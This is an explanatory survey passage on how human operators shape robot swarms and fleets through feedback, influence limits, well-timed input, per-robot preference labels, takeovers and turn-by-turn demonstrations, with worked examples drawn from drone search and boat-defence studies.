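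The user judged 90 runs in simulation, 21 in a laboratory and 9 outdoors on grass. With the final settings, the real robot passed between the obstacles both in the laboratory and outdoors. The preferred α rose from 3 in simulation to 4 in the laboratory and 5 outdoors, the highest value available. In the example with the wall, raising α from 1 to 5 would let a drone 2 metres away approach at 5 metres per second instead of 1.

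With perfect sensors and exact movements, the robot would stay out of the forbidden area at any of these values, but the user gives up the guarantee that it will also do so under the worst expected errors. Cosner and colleagues shifted the measured positions of obstacles by 10 centimetres in simulation, and minor safety violations occurred during learning. They accept this because they treat a run labelled "unsafe" as undesirable rather than catastrophic. This is reasonable for a slow walking robot but less so for drones above survivors.

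The experiment used one robot, and the user gave feedback between runs. A drone team could use the method in training flights to decide how early to slow down near walls. Engineers would set the minimum distance and a minimum margin for sensor errors, and live feedback could then change the preferred clearance above those minimums.

### Hazards that are not on the map

A filter can protect drones from a wall on the map, but not from a power line that nobody has recorded. Limiting the operator's influence can help in such cases. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall simulated a swarm that searches for the best site the way honeybees look for a nest. An operator can place beacons to attract the robots. Weak beacons affect only robots already exploring nearby, while strong ones also send robots out from the base.

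In one test, traps that destroyed robots surrounded the best site, and a simulated operator who didn't know about the traps kept using beacons to attract robots there. The swarm lost no more than 21% of its robots with weak beacons and at least 80% with strong ones. In another test, strong beacons let a misinformed operator make the swarm choose any site, however poor. With weak beacons, the swarm still chose the best site more often.

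The same limit also weakens good advice. An operator who can see a power line on camera needs more influence than the robots, which cannot detect it. Ashcraft and colleagues suggest adjusting the operator's influence during the mission, based on feedback from both the swarm and the operator. A drone system could accept a request for more clearance immediately but reduce clearance only in small steps.

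### Waiting for the team to settle

Correct feedback can also do harm if it comes too early. Suppose five drones fly side by side, 5 metres apart. The operator wants them to close up to 2 metres and then turn the line by 90 degrees around the middle drone. If the outer drones move at 3 metres per second relative to the middle one, closing up takes 2 seconds and the turn another 2.1. If the operator orders the turn immediately and this interrupts the closing up, the outer drones have to fly a quarter-circle of 15.7 metres, which takes 5.2 seconds and leaves the line too wide.

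Leaving a swarm alone for a while can improve the result, an effect that Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) call *neglect benevolence* in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*. The usual view in robot supervision is instead that robots gradually do worse without attention.

Their companion paper, *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), describes the experiment in detail. Twenty-one people guided 40 simulated ground robots through an open area to find 40 targets. At least six robots had to detect a target at the same time, so keeping the swarm together was important. Each time the operator gave a new direction, every robot misread it by a random amount. The robots then averaged their directions with those of their neighbours every two seconds until they agreed.

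Each person worked under three conditions: without delay, with a 10-second delay in both directions, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| Average result | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

Connectivity measures how well the robots' links to their neighbours hold the swarm together. It was higher with a delay because people waited to see the effect of one command before giving the next. But people found the most targets without a delay, when they gave the most commands and the swarm was least connected. The experiment shows that frequent commands can break up a swarm, but not that waiting always improves the search. People succeeded with two strategies: letting the robots agree on a direction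 first, or pulling the swarm together early.

Mathematics provides stronger evidence that waiting can be better. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proves that the effect exists for a class of linear systems and gives an algorithm for calculating the best moment for a new input. An experiment in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people can learn to come close to this moment, especially if the display shows the robots' progress towards agreement. But *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms* (Li, Nam and colleagues) reports that people almost always act too early.

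Li and colleagues tested a planning aid that chose the best order of swarm behaviours after users entered how long each should last. The 11 people with access to the aid used it for only about a quarter of their plans, and on average their robots' paths were not significantly shorter than those of people without it. The aid took up to 8 seconds to respond, which would be a long wait during a flight.

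The directional instructions in the earthquake system encourage operators to correct too early. Suppose the drones fly at 5 metres per second, the operator wants 6, and each "more" adds 0.5. Two presses set the right target. If the drones have only reached 5.3 when the operator looks again, the operator may press a third time, which raises the target to 6.5, and soon have to press "less". The model also learns from the unnecessary press. Showing the target speed beside the actual speed would prevent many such mistakes. The software could also delay routine changes until the formation has settled, but it should always carry out a request to stop or keep more distance immediately.

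### Spreading one person's influence through the team

In PLBA, every correction applies to the whole formation. HI-GVF instead lets the operator influence one robot, which passes the influence on to its neighbours. The operator chooses the robot and draws a path, and the robot receives a direction that leads it to the path and then along it, even if it first has to go around an obstacle.

Every robot also has its own target, and its neighbours have theirs. In simplified form, Zhu and colleagues combine these influences by changing each robot's intended direction, v, at the rate

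−w₀ × v + w₁ × (own target − v) + w₂ × sum of (neighbour's v − v) + w₃ × (operator's direction − v)

The last term applies only to the chosen robot. The weights determine how strongly each influence acts, and the first term keeps v from growing without limit.

Suppose three robots stand in a row, each linked to the next, and all have targets straight ahead. The operator asks the first one to turn 90 degrees to the left. With w₀ and w₁ set to 1 and w₃ to 4, the robots settle on these directions:

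| Weight of neighbours (w₂) | First robot | Second robot | Third robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71° left | 21° left | 7° left |
| 4 | 64° left | 38° left | 25° left |

A stronger link between neighbours spreads the operator's preference further, but the chosen robot follows that preference less closely because the others hold it back. A separate formation term then keeps the robots together, and the fixed filter checks the resulting velocities.

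Unlike followers that copy a leader, these robots keep pursuing their own targets, which can weaken the effect of good instructions as well as bad ones. For example, if all the robots are heading for the wrong fire because an obstacle hides a larger fire, the operator has to overcome three mistaken targets through a single robot.

Zhu and colleagues simulated such a case with three robots and five growing fires. Without an operator, the fires damaged a total area of 51,547 units. When the operator directed the robots to a larger fire partly hidden by an obstacle, the damage fell by 6%. In another run, the operator led them to a fire they hadn't detected, and the damage fell by 4%. These figures appear to come from single runs. In the first case, the fire that the robots left for later did more damage than it had without the operator, so the benefit depended on the operator judging the priorities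 correctly.

In a test with physical ground robots, the robots dealt with one target by themselves before the operator paused them with a hand gesture, drew a path with eye movements and chose a robot through a brain-computer interface. The robots then went around an obstacle to the most dangerous target, which they could not see and would otherwise have left until last. The test showed that the whole process works on real machines, but it didn't measure how much of the operator's attention it took.

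HI-GVF passes on only a direction and doesn't learn what the operator prefers. Drones could share some motion settings in the same way. If an operator asked for more clearance for a drone beside a bridge, its neighbours could increase theirs a little, and a drone farther away, over open water, could keep almost the same clearance as before. Spacing and formation are harder to share this way, because two neighbouring drones cannot keep different distances from each other.

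## Retraining the team from feedback on individual robots

Speed, spacing and clearance are numbers in a controller that engineers designed, but some of an operator's preferences don't correspond to any such number. The operator may want no two robots to cross paths, or each robot to take a different target. To meet these preferences, software can use feedback to retrain the robots' policies, the rules they use to choose actions.

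Retraining takes many examples and a lot of practice, usually in simulation, so most systems collect the feedback and change the policies between missions. An operator who objects to a robot's behavior will see an improvement in the next mission at the earliest.

### Which robot earned the rating

A rating of a whole team doesn't show which robots earned it. This is called the *credit-assignment problem*. Suppose four drones search carefully while a fifth circles over a street the team has already covered. If the operator rates the flight "good", training on that rating reinforces the circling along with the searching. GUIDE can use a live rating as a reward because it trains only one agent. PLBA also avoids the problem, because each answer sets the same values for the whole formation.

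Enough team ratings can reveal each robot's effect, but only if the robots do well or badly independently of each other. Suppose each of five drones adds 1 point to the team's rating in a good flight and subtracts 1 in a bad one, at random. The rating is then 2 points higher when a given drone flies well than when it flies badly, while the other four add random variation with a standard deviation of 2. It takes about 16 rated missions for one drone's effect to reach twice its standard error, and 36 missions in a team of ten. If two drones always do well or badly together, it is impossible to separate their effects, however many missions are rated.

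Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* that people also find whole teams hard to judge. Asking which robot contributed more is easier, but it assumes that the robots have similar jobs. A drone that hovers to relay radio signals would lose every comparison with a drone that finds victims.

MAGPIE gives each robot its own evaluator, who compares two stretches of behaviour with that robot's role in mind. The software learns a reward model for each robot and trains the team on the sum of the rewards. This assumes that a gain for one robot doesn't cause larger losses for the others. In simulated tasks, the teams did about as well as teams trained on rewards designed by engineers. However, the evaluators were simple rules rather than people, and each round of feedback required 300 comparisons per robot, so one operator with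 five drones would have to make 1,500 comparisons per round.

### Labels for single boats

An easier solution is to mark each robot as good or poor. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated boats in *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm*. Five pursuers defend an island against five evaders in an area of 3.4 by 3.4 kilometres. The evaders are faster, at 35 knots against 25, but head straight for the island. A pursuer can only turn left, turn right or hold course. With their original policy, the pursuers succeeded in 85.3% of episodes.

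The study then added three preferences, one at a time:

- *InCircle*: pursuers stay inside a designated area.
- *Crossing*: pursuers don't cross each other's paths in a risky way.
- *Assignment*: each pursuer takes one evader, according to distance.

After an episode, the evaluator labels each pursuing boat as good or poor. The software pairs each good boat with each poor one, so three good boats and two poor ones give six comparisons. A reward model scores each boat's whole journey, taking the other boats' movements into account. Training minimizes the sum of the Bradley-Terry penalty over all pairs, which pushes the scores of the good boats above those of the poor ones.

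An episode in which all five boats behave badly gives no pairs, so the model learns nothing from it. The pairs also compare robots with each other. This is reasonable for five identical boats, but Mu and colleagues' objection would apply to a team with mixed roles.

ChatGPT wrote a script that labelled the boats in place of a person, by applying fixed rules to the records of each episode. Each reward model learned from 10,000 episodes of up to five minutes, which would take a person up to 833 hours to watch in real time.

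Kim and colleagues compared these labels with labels for the whole team. The table shows how often the reward model correctly predicted the script's preference.

| Preference | Team labels | Single-robot labels |
|---|---|---|
| InCircle | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Crossing | 80.6% | 99.3% |
| Assignment | 84.0% | 94.7% |

Team labels were sufficient for InCircle, which concerns each boat's own position. Single-robot labels helped where the preference depended on how the boats moved relative to others. For Crossing, they reduced the error rate from 19.4% to 0.7%. This is good evidence that they ease the credit problem, but the model only had to recover a rule that the script applied consistently, whereas a person might call one crossing risky and let a similar one pass.

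### How much weight the feedback gets

The boats still have to defend the island, so retraining combines the original task reward with the learned scores:

objective = expected value of (task reward + λ × sum of the boats' learned scores)

The task reward and the learned score both count slightly less the later they come in an episode. The learned score is multiplied by a weight λ, which determines how much the feedback matters. Suppose the boats can either defend the island, for a task reward of 10 and a total learned score of 2, or stay neatly in their circle and let the evaders through, for a task reward of 0 and a learned score of 3. At λ = 5, defending is better, with a total of 20 against 15, but at λ = 25, staying in the circle is better, with 75 against 60.

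Retraining started from the original policy and took 10 million simulated steps, a tenth of the original training. At one second per step, that is about 116 days of sailing, so this method works between missions rather than during them. The results below use values of λ that the researchers chose after a search.

| Preference | Task success before | Task success after | Preference satisfied before | Preference satisfied after |
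|---|---|---|---|---|
| InCircle | 85.3% | 84.7% | 67.7% | 72.4% |
| Crossing | 85.3% | 89.5% | 38.6% | 45.0% |
| Assignment | 85.3% | 88.7% | 51.6% | 59.9% |

The boats followed all three preferences more often, with little or no loss of task success. But the gains were only 5 to 8 percentage points, and the boats still followed the Crossing preference less than half the time. The reward model predicted that preference almost perfectly, so most of the remaining difficulty must lie in changing the boats' behaviour. The same script provided the training labels and measured the improvement. Because the study retrained the boats only with single-robot labels, it doesn't show how much worse they would have behaved with team labels.

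Crossing and Assignment probably improved task success because they partly overlap with the task. Boats that each take a different evader also defend the island better. The learned scores for these two preferences had weak positive correlations with the task reward (0.31 and 0.20), while InCircle had a weak negative one (−0.22).

The researchers also varied λ for InCircle and Assignment. Up to λ = 5, the boats followed the preference more often and task success stayed fairly stable. At λ = 25 and above, task success fell to 0% for both. The boats still followed InCircle more and more often, staying in their circle and losing the island. As with other weighted sums, a hard limit, such as a minimum rate of task success in simulation, would rule out such a policy before use. The safe range of λ also depends on the scale of both rewards, so a value of 5 would have a different effect on another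 team.

### Why random errors did little harm

Kim and colleagues changed some labels at random to imitate unreliable evaluators. With 10% of the labels wrong, accuracy was still 99.0% for InCircle, 95.0% for Crossing and 91.0% for Assignment.

This is partly because the software compares only boats with different labels. Suppose one boat is good, another is poor, and each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. Both labels are right 81% of the time, which gives a correct comparison. Exactly one is wrong 18% of the time, so the labels match and the software makes no comparison. The poor boat beats the good one only when both labels are wrong, which happens 1% of the time. Wrong labels also create comparisons between equally good boats, but these favour each boat about equally often, so they largely cancel out.

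Human errors can be more consistent than random flips. An evaluator who mostly watches the island might always mark the outermost boat as poor. All the false comparisons would then count against that boat, and the model would learn to keep boats close to the island. The results with random flips are therefore an optimistic guide to human feedback. The researchers name inconsistent feedback on a large scale as a limitation.

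### One person switching between robots

A takeover solves part of the credit problem because the correction belongs to the robot that the person steered. It also shows what that robot should have done, while a "poor" label shows only that something was wrong.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Multi-Robot Collaboration from Single-Human Guidance*, used takeovers to teach teamwork in a game of hide-and-seek. The hiders move at 8 metres per second and the seekers at 5, so the seekers have to block escape routes together. By default, each seeker chases the nearest hider it can see. One person watches the game, selects a seeker whenever help seems useful, and clicks on the place it should go, while the other seekers continue on their own.

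The takeovers affect the game immediately, but the policies change only afterwards. In simulation, training had two stages:

1. The software learned from 8,000 games without human help. From one seeker's view, it predicted where the whole team would move, which made it pay attention to teammates.
2. It then adjusted only the last layers of the network, using 40 minutes of games with human guidance. Half of each training batch came from takeovers and half from periods when the seekers acted alone.

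With three seekers and three hiders, the best team caught all the hiders in 84.2% of games, compared with 36.4% for the simple rule. Human guidance accounts for only part of this improvement. With four seekers and four hiders, a policy that learned to predict its own position five steps ahead, without any human data, succeeded in 81.3% of games, compared with 48.7% for the rule. Adding the human data to this policy made no real difference (80.7%), because the guidance helped only after the software had learned to represent the teammates' behaviour.

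With that representation, 10 minutes of guidance improved success over the policy without human data by 22% against one hider and 29% against two. Forty minutes improved it by 43% and 60%. These tests used two seekers, one of which still followed the simple rule.

Ji and colleagues repeated the experiment with small wheeled robots and 45 minutes of guidance. In three-against-three games, the team succeeded in 16 of 20, up from 11 with the simple rule. That difference is less than two standard errors, so chance could explain it. Teams of two won only one more game than before. The best teams also mixed robots that had learned from the person with robots that had not. Still, one person taught several physical robots in under an hour without steering two at once.

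### Teaching the robots in turn

A person can also teach each robot in turn, without waiting for one to need help. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) call this Round-Robin Behavior Cloning in *R2BC*. The person drives one robot for a whole attempt at the task while the others follow their current policies. The software saves what that robot observed and did, and the person moves on to the next robot. At regular intervals, the software trains each robot's policy to copy the actions in that robot's saved examples. The policies change between attempts in a teaching session, rather than during a mission.

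The other robots' bad behavior early on is useful because the person has to avoid a teammate that drives the wrong way or make up for one that pushes too weakly, and these examples show how to recover from such situations. In four simulated tasks with two or three robots, the method matched or beat training on near-perfect demonstrations in which a program controlled the whole team at once. It became unreliable when the teammates stood still or moved at random instead of learning during training.

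The researchers also taught three small physical robots to reach separate goals and to work together to push a block. They gave the demonstrations themselves in simulation, 240 for each method and task. For comparison, they tried to steer all three robots at once with two game controllers, but could often concentrate on only one or two.

Robots taught in turn scored 5.9 times as high at pushing the block as those taught by joint demonstrations (p = 0.013). They also scored 3.25 times as high at reaching their goals, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Each average came from only five starting positions. The comparison put turn-taking at a disadvantage in one respect, because it provided only about 80 demonstrations per robot, while every joint demonstration contained examples for all three robots.

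Short takeovers during the physical tests also helped, even if the policies don't learn from them. A supervisor could pick a robot that looked stuck and steer it for three seconds while the others continued. With one such takeover, the advantage in reaching the goals grew to 3.9 times and became significant (p = 0.009).

These results show that one expert can teach a team of three robots. Mattson and colleagues had not yet tested the method with ordinary users or measured how demanding it is. Mattson also notes that the robots can still drift into situations that no demonstration covered, and that the method needs consistent demonstrations. If a person passes an obstacle on the left one day and on the right the next, a policy that averages the two may steer a robot straight into it.

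### Practising after the lessons

A robot that only copies its teacher is unlikely to become better than the teacher. Zhang, Mattson and Brown (2026), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the team continue practising in simulation after the lessons. Each robot has two policies, one that copies the person and one that learns by trial and error, and each policy produces a candidate action at every step. Other networks, called critics, estimate how much reward each combination of candidate actions would bring, and the team usually carries out one of the best combinations.

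The software can work on the credit problem without asking a person by comparing the estimated values of combinations that differ in only one robot's action. The difference shows what that robot contributes. However, the number of combinations doubles with each added robot, from 8 for three robots to 32 for five and more than a million for twenty.

One of the researchers tested this with human demonstrations in a task where two simulated robots move a ball through a narrow corridor. Only 13 of the 24 demonstrations reached the goal. The team loses about a point for each step away from the goal, and practice raised its score from −143 to −88. It overtook its human-trained starting policy in less than half the practice steps that the best alternative needed. The team's score reached −69 when a program provided the demonstrations, so the quality of the demonstrations still mattered.

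All this practice requires a known reward for the team, but in a drone search the software has to learn the reward from the operator. Zhang and colleagues suggest learning it from human preferences, so that one person could provide both the demonstrations and the goal, but they have not tested this.

### Learning across 96 robots

One much larger study involved robots that didn't work as a team. Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, had up to 96 two-armed robots practise the same task, such as packing a phone into its box, at separate tables. All the robots share one policy. Each robot succeeds or fails on its own, so the problem of dividing credit between robots doesn't arise. Unlike the methods for boats and seekers, this system retrains the policy while the robots work and regularly sends them new versions.

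The policy first learned from demonstrations and then from takeovers on up to 16 robots. The moments after a handover make poor examples, because people hesitate or move the controls abruptly. The software therefore selects its training data in several steps:

1. It keeps only attempts that ended in success.
2. It divides the actions into overlapping one-second chunks of 30 actions and uses a chunk only if the person supplied every action in it.
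3. It discards the first few chunks after each handover.
4. During training, it ignores the examples that the policy predicts worst, because a small share of examples had unusually large errors.

A three-second takeover contains 90 actions and therefore 61 complete chunks. If the software discarded the first 15, 46 would remain. A nudge of less than a second would normally contribute nothing, although a busy drone operator may only have time for a brief correction. The last step could also remove good examples, since a correct response to a rare problem is hard to predict too. None of the steps corrects for a person who took over too late.

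The table shows success rates after learning from takeovers on the three harder tasks. Each figure comes from 120 trials on two robots that had not contributed training data.

| Source of training data | Phone charging | Stool assembly | Phone packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 15.8% | 63.3% | 1.7% |
| Takeovers on 1 robot | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Takeovers on 4 robots | 59.2% | 80.0% | 32.5% |
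| Takeovers on 8 robots | 59.2% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| Takeovers on 16 robots | – | 63.3% | 67.5% |
| Takeovers from several fleet sizes combined | 60.0% | 81.7% | 79.2% |

Retraining on takeovers from a single robot did not help and sometimes did serious harm, perhaps because the policy adapted too closely to one machine and one operator. Using takeovers from more robots helped at first, but the benefit then levelled off or reversed. People may have been unable to watch and correct so many robots properly, though the data may also have changed in other ways.

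The operators' skill varied too. When six of them did the phone packaging by remote control, their success rates ranged from 25% to 95%. Keeping only successful attempts removes some of the worst examples, but leaves in the clumsy successes.

The fleet grew to 96 robots only in the last stage, when people stopped giving corrections and just marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the table. When an attempt failed, the software took up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end, looked for similar moments in successful attempts, and trained more often on the actions in those moments. With 96 robots, success at phone packaging rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. With 16 robots it reached 86.7%, but with 8 it fell to 70.8%. Each robot practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data, and the results don't separate the effect of more robots from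 that of more practice.

This removes the need for experts to steer the robots, but people still have to judge each attempt and reset the table. During one working day, the fleet completed about 24 attempts per minute, or one every 2.5 seconds on average, which is too fast for a single supervisor. Search missions are also harder to judge, because a drone that finds nobody may have searched an empty street perfectly.

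### Getting more from each takeover

Other fleet systems try to learn more from the same amount of human help. *HELP*, in which two people look after twelve robots, retrains the policy in rounds. Its software divides the robots' own recordings into stretches where a robot made progress, stood idle, went on to fail or recovered from an error, and keeps the useful ones. Training on these along with the human corrections raised the success rate 1.5 to 3 times as much as training on the corrections alone. In *ARMADA* (2025), a system in which people share control of several robots, the rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 points for an earlier method, Sirius. If each robot needs less help after every round, the same person can gradually supervise more of them.

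Takeovers can also come too early in training. In one difficult task in *Mulligan* (2026), an operator stepped in from the beginning under three schedules, for 12 hours in total. The policy did not succeed once in 637 training attempts without help. In one of these runs, rapid learning began only after the takeovers stopped, and later than in a run without an operator. Takeovers did speed up training once the policy could succeed by itself. The seekers and the phone-packing robots also had a starting policy before anyone corrected them, from simple rules in one case and demonstrations in the other. A drone team would probably also need a starting policy before it could learn much from an operator's takeovers.
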